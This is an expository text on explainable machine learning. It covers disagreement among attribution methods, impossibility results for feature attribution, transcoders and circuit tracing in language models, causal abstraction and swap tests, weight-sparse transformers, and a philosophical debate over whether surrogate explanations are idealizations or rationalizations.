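Methods for explaining a prediction often disagree even when they all query the same model. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Almost all of them compared several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Most were concerned when the methods named different top features, ranked them differently or disagreed about whether a feature had counted for or against the outcome, but not when only the numbers differed, since LIME's coefficients and SHAP's values are on different scales.

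Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures and compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of features that two top-$k$ lists have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement also requires each shared feature to have the same position in both lists.

The main example was a neural network with seven features that predicted whether COMPAS would rate a defendant as high risk. Feature agreement was fairly high, but it had to be, since any two lists of five features out of seven share at least three. The methods agreed less on other measures. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants. The network was itself a surrogate for COMPAS, so even if all six methods had agreed, they would have explained the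 network and not necessarily COMPAS.

For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods ranked patches or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP ranked patches with a correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to about two dozen academics and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

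The conflicting explanations may all be true, as with the different lines fitted to the lender's rule. One data scientist described two explanations of a refused loan that disagreed about whether bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal or against it. They could both be correct if one compared the applicant with an average person and the other described the effect of a tiny change. But someone who gets only one of them, without being told which kind it is, can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

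*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the target model so that different explanation methods agree about it, with a setting that lets the developer choose how much agreement to aim for. This would spare users some confusion, but methods can agree and still mislead. In the small lending network described earlier, for example, the refused applicant with an adequate income would get the loan if her payment record were cleared. Yet gradients and Shapley values (with a baseline of neither feature) both give that record a score of 0.

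*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that some instability is unavoidable when features are strongly correlated, because no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For the lender who recorded the same debt twice, a learning algorithm might produce the score $2x_1$, which uses the lender's own figure, or $2x_2$, which uses the credit bureau's, and the predictions would be identical. A faithful ranking puts first whichever figure the model uses, so it can change when the lender retrains the model. A ranking that always puts the same figure first is false of one of the two models. The analyst can avoid both problems only by leaving the two figures unranked relative to each other.

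### What an attribution cannot settle

Someone with a single, exactly calculated attribution may still be unable to tell what would happen if the feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for a group of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. Their main theorem makes assumptions about the method, the target and the baseline:

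- The method is complete, like integrated gradients: the attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline's average prediction.
- It is also linear, which means that if the target adds up a separate term for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own term.
- The target could be any of a wide range of functions, including ones made of straight pieces that change direction away from the case in question. Ordinary neural networks can represent such functions.
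- The baseline includes cases outside the vicinity that the user is asking about.

Suppose a lender's score has a separate term for the number of credit accounts, and an applicant with eight accounts wants to know whether to open a ninth. The baseline is someone with no accounts, who gets 0 points from this term under each of the rules below. Completeness and linearity then imply that the attribution to the number of accounts equals the points the applicant gets from this term.

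| Lender's rule | Attribution for eight accounts | Effect of a ninth account |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points per account | 40 | +5 |
| 15 points for each of the first four, then −5 for each further one | 40 | −5 |
| 10 points for each of the first four, then −10 for each further one | 0 | −10 |

If the attribution is 40, a ninth account could still help or hurt the applicant, and if it is 0, the number of accounts could still matter. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, some possible target combines any given behavior near the applicant with any given attribution.

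A user who sees only the attribution therefore can't reliably tell whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output, or whether the output responds to the feature at all. Formally, suppose she has a rule for deciding between two possible behaviours. Let its sensitivity and specificity be its chances of being right about each of them, in the worst case over all the possible targets. Then

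$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss, with 0.5 for each, already reaches this limit.

The theorem concerns the worst case, which real networks might not match, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on eight datasets of tables and images. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing when used to tell which direction of change would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to a feature. Gradients and LIME did better on simple tables, since they depend less on cases far from the one being explained, but on images every method was close to guessing.

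Despite this result, attributions still describe how a prediction differs from the baseline, and they can help with changes that move a case towards the baseline. In the loan-default experiment by Chen and colleagues, replacing an applicant's top-ranked features with average values lowered the predicted risk. The theorem also doesn't apply if the user knows that the target is linear, because a feature's attribution then has the same sign as the effect of moving the feature further from the baseline.

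### Asking the target directly

The applicant with eight accounts can answer her question by submitting an application with nine. An attribution combines the target's outputs for her and for people unlike her into one number, and she can't recover the part she needs from that number. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the target as often as necessary to find out. This can take little computation. In their own experiments, they found which direction of change would raise the output by making 20 copies of a case, varying one feature across them and comparing the outputs.

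Direct queries have limits too. The user needs access to the target, and the number of queries grows quickly if she changes many features together. She can also miss a sharp jump between two tested values.

She also has to know what to ask. The purpose-written program in the stroke audit used only queries and found all 24 planted flaws, including the reversal that the language model missed. But its developers knew which three kinds of flaw to look for, and they had given it a list of established risk factors that included visuospatial disorder.

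## Surrogates for the inside of a neural network

Queries can't reveal the order in which the lender's program checks two features, but a researcher with full access to a neural network can record the numbers it calculates on the way to an output. There are usually far too many to read, so some researchers fit surrogates to parts of the network. They can then compare the surrogates with the original in many more places, but a surrogate for a part can also produce the right numbers while calculating them differently from the original.

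### Transcoders

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Its layers update these lists one after another. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's list separately. An MLP's units are called neurons, and a neuron's value for a particular input is its activation.

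People can rarely understand an MLP by studying one neuron at a time, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common hypothesis is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, tried to untangle the concepts with transcoders. A transcoder is a wider layer that learns to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input while keeping most of its own units at zero. Researchers call these units features, but they aren't inputs like age or income, so "learned features" is a clearer name. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) gives a simple version of what training minimizes:

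$$\lVert \hat{y} - \text{MLP}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is the MLP's input, $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's output and $z$ lists the activations of the learned features. The first term penalizes a poor match with the MLP's output. The second penalizes the sum of the activations, so activating a learned feature lowers the loss only if it improves the match by more than it adds to the penalty. Researchers then label each learned feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

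A transcoder is therefore a surrogate for one component of a network. Sparse autoencoders, an older method, learn to reconstruct the activations they are given. They can show what a network represents at one point in its computation, but they don't model how an MLP turns its input into its output. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

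### Circuit tracing

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the MLPs of a language model at once. They work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and they studied an 18-layer research model and a small commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a learned feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

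$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

In these formulas, $x^{\ell}$ is a token's list of numbers at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ contains the activations of the learned features at that layer, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ estimates the MLP's output. Each $W$ is a table of weights, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to 0. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million learned features, but an average of only 88 were active per token.

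The team explains a model's answer to a prompt in five steps:

1. Replace: substitute the transcoder's estimates for the outputs of all the MLPs. The result is the replacement model.
2. Correct: run the original on the prompt, and add to each estimate whatever it needs to match the original MLP's output. These additions are the error terms.
3. Freeze: hold the attention weights, and the factors that rescale the lists of numbers, at their values from the original's run.
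4. Trace: calculate how much each token, learned feature and error term contributes to each later learned feature and to the output.
5. Prune: remove the items with little influence on the output, and draw the rest as a graph.

After the first step alone, the replacement model is a fairly poor copy. The research model's replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The team excluded prompts where the original's prediction was wrong or very confident, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher. Errors also accumulate, because a bad estimate in one layer changes the input to later layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still reports a match of about 50% without error terms.

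After the correcting and freezing steps, the copy's output for that prompt matches the original's exactly. This match is not evidence that the explanation is right, because the error terms would produce it for any transcoder, however bad. A more informative measure is how much of the graph depends on error terms, which are themselves unexplained. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt through learned features. For one prompt, the score was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a public software library, reports about 0.8 for two small open models.

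The arrows in the graph have a precise meaning. If $a_s$ is the activation of a learned feature $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of its connection to a later one $t$, the arrow between them has the value $a_s w_{s \to t}$, and

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

is the total input to $t$ before the threshold. The sum includes tokens and error terms as sources. It is exact because freezing makes everything between two learned features linear.

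One graph shows how the corrected copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. On one path, learned features respond to the final digits 6 and 9 and promote answers that end in 5. On another, features respond to the rough size of the two numbers and promote answers near 92. Together the two paths favour 95. Haiku itself might add the numbers in some other way.

### Testing the graph on the original

Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the original model. They change a learned feature's activation, insert the resulting change into the original's MLP outputs, and compare the effects with the graph. When they reversed the sign of the features for numbers ending in 6, Haiku answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the final digit became 8, as 9 + 9 would give. But when they did this for numbers ending in 9, Haiku answered 91, although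 6 + 6 would end in 2. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

They also tested the graphs more systematically on 20 prompts by switching off each learned feature and measuring how much the later ones changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences in the graphs. In another test, they made the same small changes inside the original model and the corrected copy. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The differences grew considerably over several layers.

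Some of this agreement was almost guaranteed. Suppose a graph shows that A activates B and B activates C. If the researchers suppress A while attention stays frozen, B will nearly always fall, because the arrow from A to B comes from weights that the original model also uses. Only the effect on C is a real test. In their case studies, the researchers also usually changed several features at once and picked the range of layers that gave the largest effect. These results are good evidence that the graphs identify important features, but weaker evidence for individual arrows.

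Freezing attention also leaves out part of the explanation. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph traces the prediction back to the earlier "Sally" but does not show that attention selected that word because it followed "Aunt".

### When the copy takes a different route

Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might use different mechanisms from the original. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, which can put a list in the same order by different methods.

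The cross-layer design may make the problem worse. When the research model completed "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a surrogate with one transcoder per layer showed learned features for Copenhagen activating features for Denmark, and the two groups then repeatedly reinforcing each other. In the cross-layer surrogate, features in an early layer wrote directly to all later layers, so this repeated reinforcement disappeared from the graph. If the original model does rely on it, the shorter graph is easier to read but misrepresents how the model works.

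*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that a transcoder can reproduce a model's behaviour without reproducing its steps. In a toy model of logic gates whose true steps are known, the transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. Training may encourage such shortcuts because it penalizes active features. Suppose one layer of a lending network detects that an applicant has two particular traits, and the next layer uses this to make a decision. A single cross-layer feature can produce both layers' outputs, while a faithful copy would need an active feature in each layer.

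*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tests how well transcoders can replace a network's original MLPs. It separates reconstruction, how closely a transcoder matches each MLP's output, from replacement, how closely the whole modified model matches the original. Transcoders did reasonably well on reconstruction but did worse on replacement than every variant that kept the network's own neurons and made them sparse. Ameisen and colleagues had found transcoders clearly better than neurons, but they had made the neurons sparse simply by setting weakly active ones to zero. The advantage of transcoders may therefore depend on the method used to make neurons sparse.

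Results for images are mixed. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image classifier stayed close to its normal performance when transcoders replaced only the late layers, but got worse when they replaced every layer. In *DifFRACT* (2026), an image generator produced much the same pictures for 512 prompts after transcoders replaced all 32 of its MLPs, with no error terms. The paper concludes that its transcoders are faithful enough for tracing circuits, but similar pictures are evidence only about the model's outputs.

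A narrow claim about a model's internals, such as that it plans rhymes, is easier to test than a broad one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used circuit tracing to study a range of behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including planning. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Hanna and Ameisen later studied whether language models plan rhymes by setting two conditions that must both hold for the claim to be true: the model represents the rhyming word before writing it, and that representation affects which word it writes.

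### Swapping internal values

Causal abstraction is a formal standard for saying that a simple algorithm describes a network's steps. Beckers and Halpern defined it for causal models in general, and Geiger and colleagues applied it to neural networks. The researcher first proposes an alignment, which assigns each variable of the algorithm to some of the network's internal numbers. Let $\tau$ be the function that translates those numbers into values of the variables. The alignment is consistent if

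$$\tau\big(N(h)\big) = A\big(\tau(h)\big)$$

where $h$ is an internal state, $N$ is the network's next step and $A$ is the algorithm's next step. It should make no difference whether one runs the network and then translates, or translates and then runs the algorithm.

The standard also requires the network and the algorithm to agree after interventions, which researchers usually test by swapping values between runs. They run the network on one input and save the internal values aligned with one of the algorithm's variables. Then they run the network on another input with the saved values inserted, and make the same swap for that variable in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short, is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

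The lending rule shows what this adds to fidelity. Suppose two small networks both grant a loan only to applicants with an adequate income and a clean record. One computes two internal numbers, $h_1 = \text{income}$ and $h_2 = \text{record}$, and outputs $\max(0, h_1 + h_2 - 1)$. The other computes only the total, $h = \text{income} + \text{record}$, and outputs $\max(0, h - 1)$.

The proposed algorithm stores in a variable $R$ whether the applicant's record is clean, then grants the loan if $R$ is true and her income is adequate. The analyst aligns $R$ with $h_2$ in the first network. In the second, the only internal number is $h$, so she has to align $R$ with that. Four of the 16 possible swaps are:

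| Applicant | Value copied from | Algorithm | Network with two numbers | Network with a total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate income only | Both features | Grant | Grant | Grant |
| Neither feature | Both features | Refuse | Refuse | Grant |
| Both features | Adequate income only | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Both features | Clean record only | Grant | Grant | Refuse |

For the applicant with neither feature, the algorithm now combines a clean record with a low income, so it refuses the loan. The network that keeps a total has received the approved applicant's total, including income, so it grants the loan. Over all 16 swaps, the algorithm matches the network that keeps two numbers every time and the other network 12 times. The swaps therefore distinguish two networks that make identical decisions.

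A perfect score can still be misleading. Suppose another algorithm first computes whether the applicant has both features, stores the answer in a variable $D$, and then outputs $D$. The analyst aligns $D$ with $h_1$ and $h_2$ together. Copying both numbers from another applicant always changes the network's output to that applicant's decision, and copying $D$ does the same in the algorithm, so all 16 swaps match. But at that stage the network has only stored the two features and has not yet combined them into a decision. The translation $\tau$ combines them to produce the value of $D$.

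### Many circuits for one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations pass such tests. They trained a network with two layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit (a subset of its neurons and connections).

One study found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, it found an average of 536 ways to label the neurons as logic gates that were consistent with their activations. The study also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for alignments with perfect swap accuracy. It found 159, including some for each algorithm.

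As the layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

Some of these explanations may be compatible. If a network contains two copies of the same mechanism, a circuit with either copy will work, and both circuits are in the network. Duplication can't account for the hundreds of ways to interpret a single circuit, because each interpretation assigns different logic gates to the same neurons.

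Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that there are so many explanations. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets her do so. They report that defenders of alignment methods have similarly told critics that an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't describe the usual mechanism. But someone who wants to know how the network computes XOR still doesn't know. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't settle which one was right in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

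Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. The problem may also be smaller in networks that perform more tasks. Training on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though using more than four gates didn't reduce it further. Nobody can list all the circuits in a large language model, so it's hard to say how far the result applies there. They think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should have to show why.

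### Alignments that fit almost anything

An analyst can also improve the score by making the alignment more flexible. The earlier lending network that gives more weight to income has an internal total, $3 \times \text{income} + 2 \times \text{record}$, of 5, 3, 2 or 0 for the four applicants. If the analyst aligns $R$ with this total, only 12 of the 16 swaps match.

But each applicant has a different total, so the analyst can write a lookup table from totals to applicants. To swap only the record, she looks up the applicant's total, changes the record and converts the result back. Giving the applicant with neither feature a clean record changes her total from 0 to 2, and the network refuses her, as the algorithm does. All 16 swaps now match, although the network never keeps the record separate from income. (Formally, the conversion has to be reversible, so the layer would need a spare number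 to make room for both features.)

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general version of this. Their theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- every layer has some state that would produce each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order;
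- the network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that computes the right outputs has some alignment that gives perfect swap accuracy. The theorem permits any reversible transformation of a layer's numbers. Researchers normally allow only linear ones, such as rotations, because they expect networks to represent each concept along its own direction.

Sutter and colleagues then trained flexible alignments on real networks. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm had a variable for the order in which the names appear. On language models with random weights, which can't do the task, flexible alignments reached perfect swap accuracy on test sentences. On a model with 410 million parameters, their accuracy was nearly perfect throughout training, though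 the model began to learn the task only at around step 3,000. The alignments must have supplied abilities that the models lacked.

Linear alignments approached a perfect score only after the model had learned the task, which is a good reason to prefer them. This doesn't resolve the dilemma, though, because there is growing evidence that networks represent some concepts non-linearly. A researcher may miss these concepts if she allows only linear alignments, but she can find whatever she looks for if she allows any alignment.

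One possible reply is that the theorem proves only that an alignment exists, not that a researcher could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. The experiments weaken this reply, because the alignments worked on new sentences, at least for this simple task. Researchers can also run the same search on a network with random weights as a control. If the algorithm fits that network equally well, a high score for the trained network is little evidence that it implements the algorithm.

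Linear alignments have problems too. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which they pick up "parasite" features, which imitate the proposed variable by linking parts of the network that have no causal connection. With a more flexible alignment, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends flexible alignments for harder tasks when simple alignments fail. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) addresses the narrower question of which changes of representation keep a valid abstraction valid. Its answer helps a researcher who already has a correct alignment, but not one who is still choosing between rival alignments.

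### Networks with few connections

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by training a network that is easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

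They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still did well when they held every other part of the model at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance.

In one task, the model has to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has nine connections and works in two steps:

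1. An early MLP produces two signals at the opening mark. One shows that a quotation mark is present, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, attention uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would lower the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a good score on the original task, because the researchers used the circuit to predict an error they hadn't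 yet seen.

These circuits consist of the model's own weights, so unlike a transcoder, they meet the condition that Bennetot and colleagues set for an intrinsic explanation. But nobody can read the whole model at once. The team studied three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. For harder tasks, a concept may still be spread over several neurons. More encouragingly, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have understandable roles on their own, far more than in dense models.

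The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable systems. They hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and to look for similar circuits in larger dense models.

They also tried to link a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which convert one model's activations into the other's at each stage. Training rewarded accurate conversion, and it also rewarded matching the dense model's usual predictions in mixed runs, where the computation starts in one model and continues in the other.

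To test the link, they gave the models text that opened with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's signal to the value for a single mark, and sent that change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. In a similar test, they changed a signal so that a line beginning with "return" looked like one beginning with "while". This made the dense model more likely to end the line with a colon, but the effect was weaker.

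A bridged sparse model is again a surrogate, since someone reads it to learn about the dense model. It has to match the dense model's internal stages as well as its outputs, and a linear map carries the changes between the two models, which leaves less room for the kind of conversion Sutter and colleagues warn about. However, the evidence so far consists of two hand-picked signals in a four-layer dense model. The researchers suggest that bridged models for narrow but important behaviours, such as deception or refusing requests, might be affordable even for a much larger target system.

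## Idealization or rationalization

Almost every surrogate describes its target inaccurately in some respect. LIME approximates a curve with a straight line, and a small decision tree leaves out most of what a neural network does. Critics compare such explanations to rationalizations, the respectable motives people invent for decisions they made on other grounds. Defenders compare them to idealizations such as the ideal gas law, which is also false but which physicists still use to explain why a balloon swells as it rises.

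### The charge of "ersatz understanding"

In a 2021 article on AI in health care, Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued that post hoc methods supply rationales for a black box's predictions. These rationales need not be the actual reasons for the predictions, or have any causal connection with them. A doctor who reads one may wrongly think she understands the model better. Babic and colleagues called this "ersatz understanding", and the apparent benefit "fool's gold".

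The philosopher Will Fleisher restated the complaint as an argument so that he could answer it:

1. A surrogate does not compute the same function as its target.
2. A surrogate represents its target with imperfect accuracy.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. Therefore surrogates don't provide a significant degree of understanding.

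He uses "significant" to mean enough for what people use explanations to do. This conclusion is weaker than the original charge because it doesn't require the understanding to be fake, so it is harder to refute.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises. LIME's linear model works quite differently from a neural network, and, as Rudin also argues, nobody would need the target model if an interpretable surrogate always matched it. Fleisher therefore has to reject the third premise.

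His version leaves out part of the original worry. A surrogate could agree with its target on every input and still reach its answers by different steps, like the three lending programs that make identical decisions. The third premise wouldn't apply to such a surrogate, because the surrogate is perfectly accurate. But Babic and colleagues' complaint would still apply, because the surrogate's steps wouldn't be the target's actual reasons.

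### Explaining with false models

On Fleisher's account, a person understands why something happened if she grasps information about the causal patterns behind it. A causal pattern is a regularity, possibly with exceptions, in how one thing changes when somebody intervenes on another. To grasp the information, she has to accept it and be able to use it. Understanding also comes in degrees. Someone who learns that heat and drought make wildfires more frequent understands something about them, but a climate scientist understands much more.

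False models can provide this kind of information. The ideal gas law relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$, amount $n$ and temperature $T$ of a gas, with $R$ a constant:

$$PV = nRT$$

It treats molecules as if they took up no space and never attracted one another. The van der Waals equation corrects both falsehoods with two constants, $a$ for attraction and $b$ for the molecules' own volume:

$$\left(P + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT$$

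For one mole of carbon dioxide in 25 litres at 300 kelvin, the pressures given by the ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation, with its standard constants, differ by about 0.4%. In half a litre, the ideal gas law gives 50 bar and the van der Waals equation gives 40. The ideal gas law is therefore a good guide at low pressure, and physicists know roughly where it stops being accurate.

Some explanatory models are much further from the truth. Vampire bats that have fed will regurgitate blood for others that have failed to find a meal. To explain how this habit could evolve, biologists use a model in which pairs of bats play the same game repeatedly, and each does better in the long run by returning favours. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Sexual reproduction and chance affect how real bats evolve, but modellers leave them out because they would obscure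 this long-run advantage.

Fleisher argues that LIME's falsehoods resemble the idealizations used in science. They simplify the explanation, isolate one causal pattern, and flag features that make no difference. He treats these marks as evidence, not proof, that a falsehood is a useful idealization, and only when the model already has the ordinary virtues of a good model, such as accurate predictions.

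LIME's explanations are simple, but Fleisher admits that many worthless explanations are too, so this mark depends heavily on the accuracy condition. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos found that linear surrogates don't always meet that condition.

LIME isolates a pattern by concentrating on cases similar to the one it explains. A feature that would matter only after a drastic change may therefore get no weight in the explanation. Fleisher defends this by arguing that people can make small changes more easily than large ones. However, LIME measures the size of a change in the data, not the effort it takes. An applicant could make a large change to her record by closing six store cards in an afternoon, while a small rise in salary might take her years. The defence also doesn't apply to KernelSHAP, whose weights don't favour cases near the original.

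### What a zero weight means

The ideal gas law sets molecular attraction to zero, from which a physicist can learn that attraction hardly affects the pressure under the conditions where the law works. Fleisher thinks LIME flags irrelevant features in the same way when it gives them no weight or greys out parts of a photograph. In his example, a classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies, but LIME greyed out the animals and left the snow visible. A developer who sees this can suspect that the animal makes no difference to the label.

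The suspicion is worth testing because a surrogate can give a feature a weight of zero even when that feature matters. This can happen when a strict limit on the number of features makes the surrogate drop one that the applicant needs.

A backup can also hide a feature's importance. Suppose a lender grants a loan to anyone who has savings or a guarantor, and an analyst explains the decision for an applicant who has both. With a narrow kernel ($\sigma = 0.5$), LIME's line gives these scores:

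| Savings | Guarantor | Lender's output | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |

Both slopes are 0.02, so a chart with one decimal place would show both as zero. Each zero is right on its own, because the applicant could lose either her savings or her guarantor and still get the loan. But a reader would naturally conclude that she could lose both and still get it, when in fact the lender would refuse her.

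Fidelity measures may not reveal the problem. With LIME's weights and a cutoff of 0.5, the surrogate agrees with the lender 99.97% of the time, because it fails only on applicants with neither feature, and the kernel gives them almost no weight. An analyst who reported only the agreement rate would think the surrogate was excellent. Yet the weighted $R^2$ is only 0.04, because those applicants are also the only ones for whom the lender's output differs.

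Opposite effects can also cancel out. Suppose a fraud check passes an application if the applicant and the credit bureau agree on whether she has a mortgage. Changing either answer alone always reverses the result. But if the analyst counts the four possible combinations of answers equally, the best linear fit always predicts 1/2 and gives both answers a weight of 0.

Physicists are also better placed than most users of LIME to recognise a deliberate falsehood. Anyone who has studied gases knows that molecules attract one another, so she understands that a model that sets this attraction to zero is a simplification. A loan applicant who sees no bar for "guarantor" on a chart has no such background knowledge, so she will probably conclude that the lender ignores guarantors.

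Fleisher concedes that current methods often contradict one another, that attackers can fool them, and that successful uses may be relatively rare at the moment. If successful uses are rare, the third premise is true of current methods, because it says only that an explanation with both faults *probably* fails to provide significant understanding. His argument does refute the stronger claim that no surrogate with these faults could provide such understanding. To find out which surrogates succeed, researchers need a test that not every idealization passes.

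### Sullivan's framework

Scientists reject some idealizations. *SIDEs* (Sullivan 2024) describes a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that capped the spread of nitrogen from roads at five kilometres but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. The modellers set the cap to save computation, then later removed it because it shifted blame from motorways to farms. The ideal gas law and the nitrogen model both contain known falsehoods, so falsehood alone can't explain why one is acceptable and the other isn't.

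Sullivan's framework, whose name stands for separating idealizations from deceptive explanations, asks about four things in order:

1. Purpose: what is the explanation for, and what does its user need to know about the model?
2. Idealization practice: what kind of distortion does the method introduce, and what justifies that kind?
3. Ideals and rules: what standard should the distortion meet, and what test would show that it does?
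4. User-facing explanation: do the people who receive the explanation understand its purpose and limits?

An idealization fails if any stage is inadequate or if the stages don't fit together. For example, an explanation written for engineers could be accurate but fail as advice to an applicant.

Sullivan's working hypothesis is that explanation methods aim at minimalist idealization. The philosopher Michael Strevens developed this account, on which a good model keeps the factors that make a difference and distorts only those that don't. The ideal gas law meets this standard at low pressure. It leaves out the interactions between molecules, but physicists can add them back term by term, and each term changes the result less than the one before.

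She then suggests three ways to test whether a surrogate $g$ meets the same standard for a target $f$:

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Map | $g(x) = f(x)$ for every input $x$ |
| Elimination | $f$ gives the same decision after the removal of any set of features that $g$ treats as irrelevant |
| Prob | One of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold $t$ |

The map rule covers only the outputs, not which features the surrogate uses. Elimination tests the zeros directly, and an analyst can apply it to one decision at a time.

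The elimination rule applies to any combination of the supposedly irrelevant features, so an analyst has to test every combination. The lender that accepts savings or a guarantor passes if she removes one feature but fails if she removes both. In the fraud check, changing one answer alters the result but changing both doesn't. Two features require only three tests, but 20 require more than a million, so in practice she can test only a sample. She also has to decide what "removing" a feature means when the model needs a value for it, the same choice that affects Shapley values.

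If a surrogate matched its target on every possible input, it would also pass elimination, because a feature it ignored could not affect the target. But analysts usually measure agreement on realistic cases, and elimination creates altered ones. For example, the surrogate that relied on applicants' stated income would fail elimination if the analyst changed the employer's figure but left the stated income the same.

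Sullivan finds that LIME and SHAP fail the map rule. She cites tests in which the best method reached almost 85% agreement with the black box, and LIME often did worse. A threshold of 80% would let some methods pass the prob version. She thinks this might be enough for debugging, but not for someone who wants the actual reason for a decision about them.

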